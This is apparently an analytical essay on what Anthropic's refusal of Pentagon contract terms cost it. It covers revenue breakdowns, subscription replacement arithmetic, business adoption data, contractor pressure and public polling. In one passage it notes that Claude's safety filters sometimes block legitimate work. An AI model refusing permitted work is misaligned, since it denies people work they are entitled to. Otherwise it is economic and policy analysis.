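At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $184 million a day. Its two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, little more than one day's sales.

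The published figures divide revenue by how customers pay, which only partly shows who they are. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%).

| Type of buyer | Usual way of paying | Revenue, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Flat subscription, sometimes with extra usage | Mostly within the $6.9 billion from subscriptions |
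| Developers | By usage | Mostly within the $26.3 billion from usage |
| Businesses | Price per employee, usage or both | Spread across both |
| Governments | Contracts, directly or through other suppliers | No separate figure; the March forecast implies about $375 million |

Consumers probably provide less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, because the subscription total also includes plans that companies buy for their staff. Public bodies would have provided about 1% if the government forecast had come true.

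Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports about $13.1 billion in usage revenue for the first half of the year, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. Subscriptions must then have brought in about $3.7 billion between July and September, or $1.2 billion a month, which is more in one quarter than in the whole first half. At $20 a month each, the roughly 700,000 Americans who started paying for Claude between January and April would account for about 1% of that monthly revenue. Even if the dispute had brought in all of them, most of Anthropic's subscription revenue would come from others, such as office teams, subscribers abroad and heavy users on the expensive plans.

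Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small number of large customers. Just over 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and together accounted for 74% of sales. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $2.2 billion a year each on average. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic about as much as the lower end of Rao's "multiple billions".

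Anthropic has disclosed that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms provided an estimated 5 to 7% of revenue in the same nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those breaches will have nothing to do with safety, but strictly enforcing its rules on ordinary customers could cost Anthropic several times more than the public-sector business it put at risk over the Pentagon's demand.

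OpenAI depends much more on the public than Anthropic does. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% would use Claude. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was reportedly $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic looks 70% larger by that measure, but the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys a dollar of usage through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole dollar and OpenAI records only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

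Consumers could therefore threaten a larger part of OpenAI's business by boycotting it than they could add to Anthropic's by buying from it in support. The February protests might have put more financial pressure on OpenAI to copy Anthropic's limits if more paying customers had left.

### How growth can hide a loss

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). "Material" means large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The wording leaves open whether any losses had already occurred. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

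Revenue might have grown even faster without the penalty. If it would otherwise have grown by 150% in the second quarter instead of 144%, the penalty cost the company about $270 million in revenue in three months. That loss would be too small to detect from the totals, yet it is nearly twice the annual value of the Pentagon's own business.

The slower growth in the third quarter is equally hard to attribute. Mowshowitz blames unpopular model releases, data retention problems with one model and strong competition from OpenAI. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The designation may also have slowed growth by making customers cautious, but it had been in force since March, so it does not easily explain why growth fell in July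 and not before.

Most of the growth came from people who were already customers before the dispute. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. Third-quarter revenue was just over 12 times that of a year before. If the two measures cover similar periods, older customers provided nearly three-quarters of that revenue. They mainly used Claude for more work, so their increased spending is weak evidence of whether they approved of the refusal or were frightened by the government's response.

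A shortage of computing power probably also reduced the loss. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion renting computing capacity at short notice and at high prices. When a customer leaves, a company in that position can give the capacity to another customer or rent less of it, so it loses less profit than it would if its machines stood idle.

This protection may not last. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year of 30 September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. Once the company has to pay for capacity whether or not anyone uses it, a spillover loss would come almost entirely out of profit, so the same designation could hurt far more in 2028 than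 it did in 2026.

Rao's spiral did not start. In May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. By the end of September the company had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover a loss of $2 billion a year for a long time. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute, but their behaviour is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of confidence.

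The refusal looks less expensive in hindsight than it did in February, when Amodei had to decide, because Anthropic's revenue has since grown. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $80 billion at the end of October 2026. A loss of $2 billion would have been 22% of the earlier figure and is 2.5% of the later one.

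### Replacing the money at $20 a month

A subscriber on the standard plan pays $240 a year, so replacing $150 million a year takes 625,000 extra subscribers, and replacing $2 billion takes about 8.3 million. These numbers leave out the cost of serving those subscribers and the fact that many soon cancel.

Egan and colleagues found that 20 to 45% of customers still pay after a year, depending on the company. The next table shows how many people a company would have to recruit each year just to replace the customers it lost that year.

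| Yearly revenue to replace | Subscribers needed | New recruits a year if 45% stay | New recruits a year if 20% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 625,000 | 344,000 | 500,000 |
| $500 million | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |
| $2 billion | 8.3 million | 4.6 million | 6.7 million |

The true numbers are higher, because some replacements also leave within the year. If people cancelled at a steady monthly rate, keeping 625,000 subscribers would take about 480,000 recruits a year at 45% retention and 940,000 at 20%. Keeping 8.3 million would take 6.4 million at 45% retention and 12.6 million at 20%.

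Replacing the Pentagon's own business looks achievable. About a million Americans were paying for Claude in April, so 625,000 extra subscribers would be a large but not absurd increase, especially with customers abroad. But they must be people who would not have subscribed otherwise, and Anthropic would need hundreds of thousands more every year. A dispute can attract subscribers once, while it is in the news, but in later years the company would have to find new supporters for a refusal that most of the public had forgotten.

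Replacing $2 billion with ordinary subscriptions is close to impossible in the United States alone. Anthropic would need 8.3 million subscribers, but only about 6 million Americans were paying any of the four main AI companies in April.

Far fewer customers would be needed if each spent more. At $63 a month, the average among Anthropic's customers in the March card data, about 200,000 people would replace $150 million and 2.6 million would replace $2 billion. If about 156,000 existing subscribers moved from the $20 plan to the $100 plan, they would bring in an extra $150 million a year, though people rarely pay five times as much for a chatbot unless they need it for work.

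Costs matter only if they differ between consumers and government agencies. Kahn reports that running the models for customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If that rate is the same for both groups, the numbers above don't change. But subscribers who use a flat-price plan heavily cost more to serve, and advertising and app store fees reduce the profit further. If Anthropic kept 30 cents of each consumer dollar and 50 cents of each government dollar, it would need about 1.04 million subscribers to replace the profit on $150 million of government revenue.

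Anthropic could earn the same sum much more easily from businesses. Fifteen customers spending $10 million each would bring in $150 million, and about 250 of its customers already spend more than $10 million. A few large companies that valued the refusal could bring in as much revenue as 625,000 people who had cancelled ChatGPT, although a few that feared the government could do as much damage.

### Powers that customers cannot offset

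The sum holds only if Anthropic remains free to sell to everyone else. In June 2026 the government showed that it could restrict those sales too. The Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but Americans also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly separate the users covered by the restrictions from everyone else. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions. The department later lifted them, and Anthropic restored the models. According to Business Standard, the prospectus warns that something similar could happen again.

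An interruption like this can cost more than a lost contract. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If 25% of that depended on the two models and none of those customers switched to another version of Claude, five days without the models would cost $159 million, slightly more than a year of the Pentagon business. The real loss was probably smaller because many customers could use an older model, but the same action against every Claude model would have stopped nearly all sales.

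Hegseth welcomed the restrictions, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His comment is weak evidence that the February refusal caused them, because they came from another department and concerned particular models. Whatever the motive, consumer support does little to protect a company from such restrictions. Subscribers' money makes the company less dependent on the government as a buyer, but the government can cut off that income too as a regulator. Customers could still help by complaining to their representatives, and a model is harder to ban when millions of voters use it every day.

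Contract terms can also affect companies other than the supplier that refuses them. Hegseth's January memorandum applies to every AI contract, so a company that rejects the lawful-use clause loses access to the whole Pentagon market. The version offered to Anthropic also covered contractors and subcontractors. A small firm that builds logistics software on Claude and hopes to sell it to the army would need permission that Anthropic won't give, so it may well choose another model from the start. Anthropic would lose that sale without any official threatening the firm, and estimates of the damage would probably miss it.

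The designation works in a similar way, but a court can strike it down. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the lawful-use clause in place, and the loss caused by that clause would continue for as long as both the clause and Anthropic's two limits remained.

In the February post, Trump threatened more direct measures, promising to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. These outcomes seem unlikely, but selling more subscriptions cannot protect a company from them.

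### The defence business Anthropic might have had

Any estimate of the cost should also include contracts Anthropic had not yet won. Ramasamy told the court that the company's public-sector revenue run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that it expected this business to reach "multiple billions" within five years.

Consumers would have to replace much more revenue if government sales would otherwise have grown. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's public-sector revenue would have risen in equal steps from $500 million in 2026 to $2.5 billion in 2030. The total over the five years would have been $7.5 billion, ten times what a flat $150 million a year would bring. Replacing it would take the equivalent of 2.1 million extra consumer subscriptions in the first year and 10.4 million in the last. The persistence discussed earlier would not be enough, because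 even supporters who never cancelled would cover a smaller share of the loss each year.

There are good reasons to discount the forecast. A fourfold rise in one month usually means that the starting figure was small or that one large deal came in, and neither is much help in predicting the next five years. The forecast also came from a declaration meant to show how much the company stood to lose. The Pentagon was likely to spread its spending in any case. In June it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" and would use a range of models. Even if Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses, it would have had to share that growing budget with OpenAI and others, and a later administration could have spent the money differently.

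## Do developers and businesses reward safety commitments?

A few large business customers could replace the revenue Anthropic got directly from the Pentagon, but only if they wanted Anthropic's two limits on military use, or at least didn't mind them. Many more companies have started paying for Claude since February 2026, but there is little sign that they did so because of the limits. Most business customers known to have reacted to the dispute became more cautious.

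### How developers choose a model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on developers. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. The data cover each model's daily usage throughout 2025, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers bill for. The paper matches usage to prices and to scores on standard ability tests, and compares some results with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four economists who wrote it work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

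Popular models lost their lead within months. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year. They accounted for about 30% of usage in September and about 60% in December. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

This turnover came largely from new usage, so it is less discouraging than it sounds for a supplier that relies on its reputation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week, helped by subsidised prices and free access in a popular coding app, but use of Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on its earlier trend. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*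 suggests that developers may stay with a model because testing a replacement takes more work than it seems, or because they have built their software around it. If so, a use commitment is most likely to affect a developer's choice at the start of a new project, when there is no existing software to rebuild.

Developers also don't just buy the cheapest model that can do the job. Open-source models, which any company can download and host, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same test scores. Yet their share of usage rose only from about 25% in January to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about open-source models' reputation, privacy or support.

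Prices differ widely even between companies hosting the same open-source model. When one of these hosts raises its price by 10%, its usage falls by about 11%. If the hosts' services were identical and customers cared only about price, nearly all of that host's customers would leave. The hosts differ in speed, reliability, nationality and what they do with customers' data.

Several models stay in use because tasks differ. Programmers on OpenRouter choose models close to the best available, while people who need translations mostly use weaker, cheaper ones. In the month to 6 December 2025, users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. A developer who objects to one supplier can therefore usually find another that is good enough.

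These results do not rule out that a supplier's conduct matters to buyers, but they do not show that it does. In a statistical analysis of prices for 152 AI models, adding the identity of the company that made each one raised the share of price variation explained from 46% to 59%. Part of that rise would occur even if company identity had no effect on price, because the sample has many companies relative to the number of models. The rest could just as easily reflect customer support, brand, or qualities that tests do not capture as approval of the company's promises.

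The study does not measure conduct, and its data end before the Pentagon dispute. The OpenRouter figures are mostly totals for each model, so they would not show a change if a hundred developers left Claude on principle and a hundred similar ones arrived. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups that chose a service designed for easy switching. A bank that has spent months getting a supplier through its legal and security reviews would presumably switch more slowly.

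### Business adoption before and after February

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for companies, publishes a monthly index of business spending on AI. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a company as an adopter of a supplier's AI if it paid that supplier anything that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's average monthly gain since the row above |
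|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| February | 24.4% | About 35% | 4.9 points |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | 6.2 points |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 3.8 points |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 4.0 points |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 0.7 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 0.5 points |

Anthropic's largest gain came in March, the month of the designation. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that this made the government's threat less credible. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April.

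It is hard to credit the dispute with much of this growth, because February had already set a record for Anthropic, and almost all of February came before the orders of the 27th. If March would otherwise have matched February, the dispute and everything else new in March together added 1.3% of businesses, or about 1,100 companies in a sample of 85,000. That is a net figure, so it may combine gains from companies that joined out of approval with losses from others that stayed away out of fear.

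Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, has made the best case that something other than price and performance attracts businesses to Claude. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Anthropic won about 70% of the first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI in February. It did so even though OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Claude Code and roughly as good, and even though Anthropic was limiting customers' usage because it was short of computing power. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", and that companies might be choosing it partly to signal their identity. His examples were the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who both started using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

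But most of the companies behind the 70% figure had made their choice before that deal. Claude was popular with engineers from early on, and they may have preferred working with it regardless of what the tests showed. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

Most of Anthropic's business customers also kept paying OpenAI. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both in January, twice the share of a year earlier. By October the share was at least 28.6%, because the shares paying each company add up to 85.4% but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. That overlap is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers in the sample. These businesses may have good practical reasons, such as teams that prefer different tools, but OpenAI loses little when they pay for both, as with consumers who do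 the same.

### The few companies that matter most

The index counts how many companies pay, not how much they spend, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes. A bank that halved its Claude contract would still count as an adopter. This matters because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If a tenth of the other 99% spent a typical amount for that group and moved all of it to Anthropic on principle, they would shift only about 2% of that revenue.

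Acting on principle also costs much more for the companies that matter most, the heaviest spenders. The median business spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the typical company in the top 1% spends $10,200. If a competitor offered the same quality for 10% less, staying with a preferred supplier would cost the median business about $20 per employee per year and the typical top 1% company more than $12,000.

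Price has become more important since the dispute began. Businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by early autumn, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Suppliers had cut their prices, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also found that many businesses were still sensitive to the price of the best models.

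SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, offers a rough test of whether businesses avoid a supplier for political reasons, because the politics of its owner, Elon Musk, drove away many Tesla buyers. Yet the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, and Kharazian reports that it is the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. It started from a low base, and some companies may well be avoiding it, but plenty of others are willing to buy a useful coding tool from Musk.

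### Customers who stepped back

Individual contracts are less reassuring than the index. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation within days, expressing "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with the company. In a court declaration reported by The Standard, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, described the effect on several deals. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, saying the situation with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more.

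Smith also said that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Wired reported that two financial firms, with deals together worth $80 million, wanted a free right to cancel. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* reported that, by the court hearing in late March, another financial firm had halted talks over a $50 million contract and a pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months.

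A free right to cancel lets a customer keep using Claude while shifting the political risk to Anthropic. The customer loses little if the government widens its ban, but Anthropic can no longer count on the revenue when it plans how much computing power to buy. These customers wanted the right to leave because Anthropic had kept a use commitment, which is the reverse of a contract term that lets a customer leave if its supplier abandons one.

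The examples come from Anthropic's side of the lawsuit, and its lawyers had no reason to mention customers it gained because of the refusal. The sums were also modest, since $180 million was little more than 1% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time. But the examples do show that some large buyers treated the dispute as a business risk, including finance and pharmaceutical companies, whose main business is not defence.

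### Why contractors pass the pressure on

A company that sells to the government may drop Claude even if using it is legal. Suppose a contractor makes $1 billion a year in profit from Pentagon work, and Claude is worth $20 million a year more to it than the next best model. The contractor is better off dropping Claude if doing so reduces its chance of losing the Pentagon work by more than two percentage points. A court ruling in Anthropic's favour lowers that risk, but a nervous executive might still put it above 2%.

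A contractor can leave a supplier more easily if it already uses several models. Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" from looking to other suppliers because it did not depend on any single one, O'Brien and Toropin reported. Using several models makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI on principle or Anthropic out of fear.

A contractor can find it difficult to limit Claude to commercial work. The rules under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, so its marketing staff should be able to use Claude. But its programmers may use Claude to write commercial software that later becomes part of a product for the army. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. The safest response is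 to ban Claude throughout the company, which goes further than either designation requires.

Officials also applied pressure through contracts. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer extended the prohibition to all contracts with defence industry partners and told staff to write it into current and future agreements. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. The court found that by late March many contractors were looking to end their reliance on Claude.

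The large cloud companies could have passed on far more government pressure than any ordinary contractor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their customers and also sell to the US military. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied the chips and data centres for training its models. A customer cut off by one cloud company could buy from another or directly from Anthropic. But even Anthropic's own service probably runs on the big cloud companies' machines, according to Demirer and colleagues.

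Hegseth's ban on contractors working with Anthropic would have covered these companies too. Judge Lin called it a "secondary boycott", an attempt to hurt a company by forcing others to stop dealing with it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that barring Anthropic from working with defence contractors would be "a death blow" (*Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

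None of this had happened by the time Lin suspended the order, and the cloud companies had strong reasons to read it narrowly. Amazon stood to lose a valuable investment and a large customer for its data centres. Microsoft kept Claude available for work outside defence. The military would also find it much harder to replace Amazon or Microsoft than to replace Anthropic, so a threat to drop them is less believable. Because Anthropic depends on a few distributors, the government can put pressure on it through them, but they can resist better than a small contractor can. Their interests could change if a competitor's models became more profitable to sell.

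### Would a business prefer a supplier that refuses?

Companies arguably should value what Anthropic did. Any business that puts customer records or source code into a model relies on promises from its supplier that it cannot fully check. A supplier that kept an unrelated promise despite government threats has given some evidence that it would keep those promises too. Anthropic's two limits were also predictable, because they had applied to its Pentagon work from the beginning. A supplier that changes its terms whenever an official objects may be harder to plan around.

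Independence from political demands could appeal especially to foreign companies, which may worry about an American supplier handing over their data. But the surveillance commitment protects Americans, so a German manufacturer gains nothing from it directly. The manufacturer would have to infer from Anthropic's refusal that Anthropic would also resist a demand for German data, which is a different legal question.

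Refusing a government's demands can also make a supplier less dependable. A business that built its software on Claude in 2026 had to consider whether its government customers would object. The export restrictions in June also interrupted service for customers with no military ties. A week without the model could matter more to a hospital or a payments company than the principle behind the earlier refusal, even if the two events had separate causes.

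Some technology executives praised Anthropic's stance in February, Bloomberg Government reported, although some of the company's investors feared that it would look anti-American. Clearinghouse lists four technology trade associations, including TechNet, among the groups that filed in support of Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, trade associations said their members feared that the government could treat them the same way without any findings or process. A company can have that fear without having an opinion on autonomous weapons, so this support was more for fair treatment of contractors than for Anthropic's use commitments.

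Companies that say they want "safe" or "trustworthy" AI also often mix together several kinds of promise. Most businesses benefit directly if a model makes fewer errors, stays available and keeps their data private, but a supermarket using AI to manage stock gains nothing from limits on military use. Some safeguards can even hinder customers. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, and they sometimes block legitimate work. A company might therefore choose Claude for its data protection and tolerate the filters without ever considering limits on military use.

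A buyer survey can separate these motives only if it makes people choose between them. Researchers could show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary suppliers that differ in price, accuracy, uptime, data protection and limits on military use, then calculate how much extra the managers would pay for each feature. Asking whether they value a "responsible" supplier would not work, because nearly everyone would say yes, and a bank might mean only that it wants its data kept secure. Researchers would also need to separate government contractors from other companies and weight the answers by spending, since a few hundred heavy users can bring a supplier more revenue than tens of thousands of small firms.

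Signed contracts would be even better evidence. If companies valued Anthropic's limits on military use, some might accept a higher price or a longer commitment in return for a guarantee that the limits would stay. In the deals described in court, customers asked for shorter terms, smaller commitments and easier ways to end the contract.

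## Which commitments can customers see, and which do they want?

Customers can reward a company for keeping a promise only if they can tell that it did. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence quality" for a feature that buyers cannot check even after using the product.

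Most AI safety work is a credence quality, meaning that customers cannot judge it even after using the product. A subscriber can tell within days whether Claude writes good emails, but not how thoroughly Anthropic tested whether it would help someone make biological weapons, or how well the company protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. A careless company's model would write emails just as well. The worst risks are also rare, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that a company had been careful. Anthropic's limits on military use were even harder to check, because Anthropic itself could not see what military users typed into Claude.

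The reputation model is weaker when customers cannot see what a company does. At 5% interest, the model predicts that a company will stay honest unless cheating earns more than 21 times the honest profit, but this assumes that customers find out at once. If they instead have a one-in-ten chance of finding out in each period, and the company can keep cheating until they do, the limit falls to 3 times. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it falls to 1.2 times, so cheating pays if it raises profit by more than 20%.

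AI companies publish long safety documents, but customers have to trust those too. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei noted that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

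Ordinary subscribers can hardly be expected to judge which AI companies are safe when people who know far more disagree. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Paying for ethics that buyers cannot see

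Shoppers sometimes pay for qualities they can't verify even after buying. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira report an experiment in 26 New England supermarkets. They put a Fair Trade label on the two best-selling coffees in some shops and a generic placebo label in others, to separate the effect of the ethical claim from the effect of having any label. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

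However, only some shoppers were willing to pay more for fair trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% price increase, but a 9% increase on the cheaper coffee cut its sales by 30%, so its revenue fell by about 24%.

AI subscribers look more like the buyers of the cheaper coffee. The card-payment study by Egan and colleagues estimated that a 10% price increase would reduce demand for a chatbot by 46%, an even stronger reaction. A company with a good safety reputation might therefore win customers at the usual $20 a month but lose many of them at $22.

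Surveys tend to suggest stronger demand for ethical products than purchases do. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin) notes that most consumers tell researchers they would pay extra for fair trade coffee, but what people bought had not clearly shown that they would. *The Socially Conscious Consumer* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes the same mismatch for clothes. Shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops, yet the market for ethically labelled clothing is small.

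Researchers have found a similar gap in privacy, where the buyer's own interests are at stake. Zou cites a 2007 study that found a difference between what people said they would disclose and what they did disclose. Zou also cites a 2017 experiment in which small incentives outweighed stated preferences, with MIT students giving away their friends' email addresses for pizza.

In Zou's own survey of AI assistant users, from June 2026, more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. But about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

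Zou also ran a choice experiment to calculate how much cheaper an AI plan would have to be to make up for human review of conversations, training on conversations or sponsored answers. Each person chose six times between two imaginary plans, or neither, and the plans differed in price and these three privacy features.

| Feature people wanted to avoid | Value of avoiding it, per month |
|---|---|
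| Human reviewers reading conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

Participants in Zou's experiment valued avoiding human review at more than half the price of a standard subscription, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Zou suggests that people worry about an employer, a contractor or a government reading their words, which is close to the fear behind Anthropic's limit on surveillance. But participants didn't spend real money, and price was still the most common main reason for their choices. Zou works for Profound, a company that studies how people use AI assistants.

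There is also some evidence that people will pay for guaranteed protection. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label that ruled out any leak of their data. The average bid was close to the label's economic value, and people who used the personalised AI bid more than the label was worth to them. According to the paper, the guarantee may explain the result, and many real labels cannot remove uncertainty so completely.

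These experiments all concern harm to the buyer. A safeguard against bioweapons protects everyone, whether or not they subscribe, so each customer has a reason to let others pay for it. The experiments also don't measure what people would pay for a limit on military use or a promise to pause training. People would probably pay less for either than they would for privacy.

A safety reputation may bring in customers without letting a company charge them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that a one-unit increase in trust in AI raised the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by 52%. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one unit more trusting would. But among people willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to how much they would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so a reputation for being safer than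 competitors could have a different effect.

### Which side did Americans take?

Most Americans who had an opinion on the Pentagon dispute sided with Anthropic. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access. More respondents opposed (45%) than supported (35%) using emergency laws to force a company to comply.

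Answers differed by party, but less than one might expect. ITIF (2026) reported that 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported the companies' right to set such limits. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39% thought it was government overreach.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found a much deeper divide, as the table shows.

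| Voters | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth and the department |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Change Research described the dispute as between Anthropic and Hegseth, which encourages people to answer along party lines. Morning Consult also finished its interviews before Trump attacked the company, so Republicans had not yet heard his criticism.

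Surveillance on its own divides the parties less. In a March poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), only 12% of likely voters, and 17% of Republicans, wanted Congress to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers without reforms. A company that refused only to help with domestic surveillance might find supporters in both parties, though a president could turn one party against it.

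Few of the people who sympathised with Anthropic became paying customers. About 0.5% of American consumers in the card-payment study were paying Anthropic in April. Even if all of them agreed with the refusal, they would make up about 1% of the people who sided with the company.

The dispute may not have done much for Claude's reputation among people who don't use it, either. In Zou's June survey, 41% of those who knew of Claude but had not used it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini among people who knew of those assistants but had not used them. Among Claude's users the figure was 76%, perhaps because using it builds trust or because people who already trusted it were more likely to try it. Without a similar survey from January, we can't tell whether the 41% was lower before the refusal.

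Americans show more interest in making every company behave safely than in paying one company to do so. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An October poll by AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Someone can hold these views and still buy the cheapest good chatbot, because a single subscription changes almost nothing, whereas a law would cover all the companies.

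### One refusal and three retreats

AI companies have also dropped promises, with far less reaction from customers than Anthropic got for keeping one.

| Date | Company | What it dropped | What it kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" uses | Ban on using its services to develop or use weapons |
| February 2025 | Google | Pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | General commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights |
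| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing | Limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

OpenAI dropped its military ban when it rewrote its usage policies, which it said was meant to make them clearer. The news site The Intercept noticed the change two days later. OpenAI said the old wording would have ruled out work it considered beneficial, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency.

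In 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. It removed the whole list in February 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

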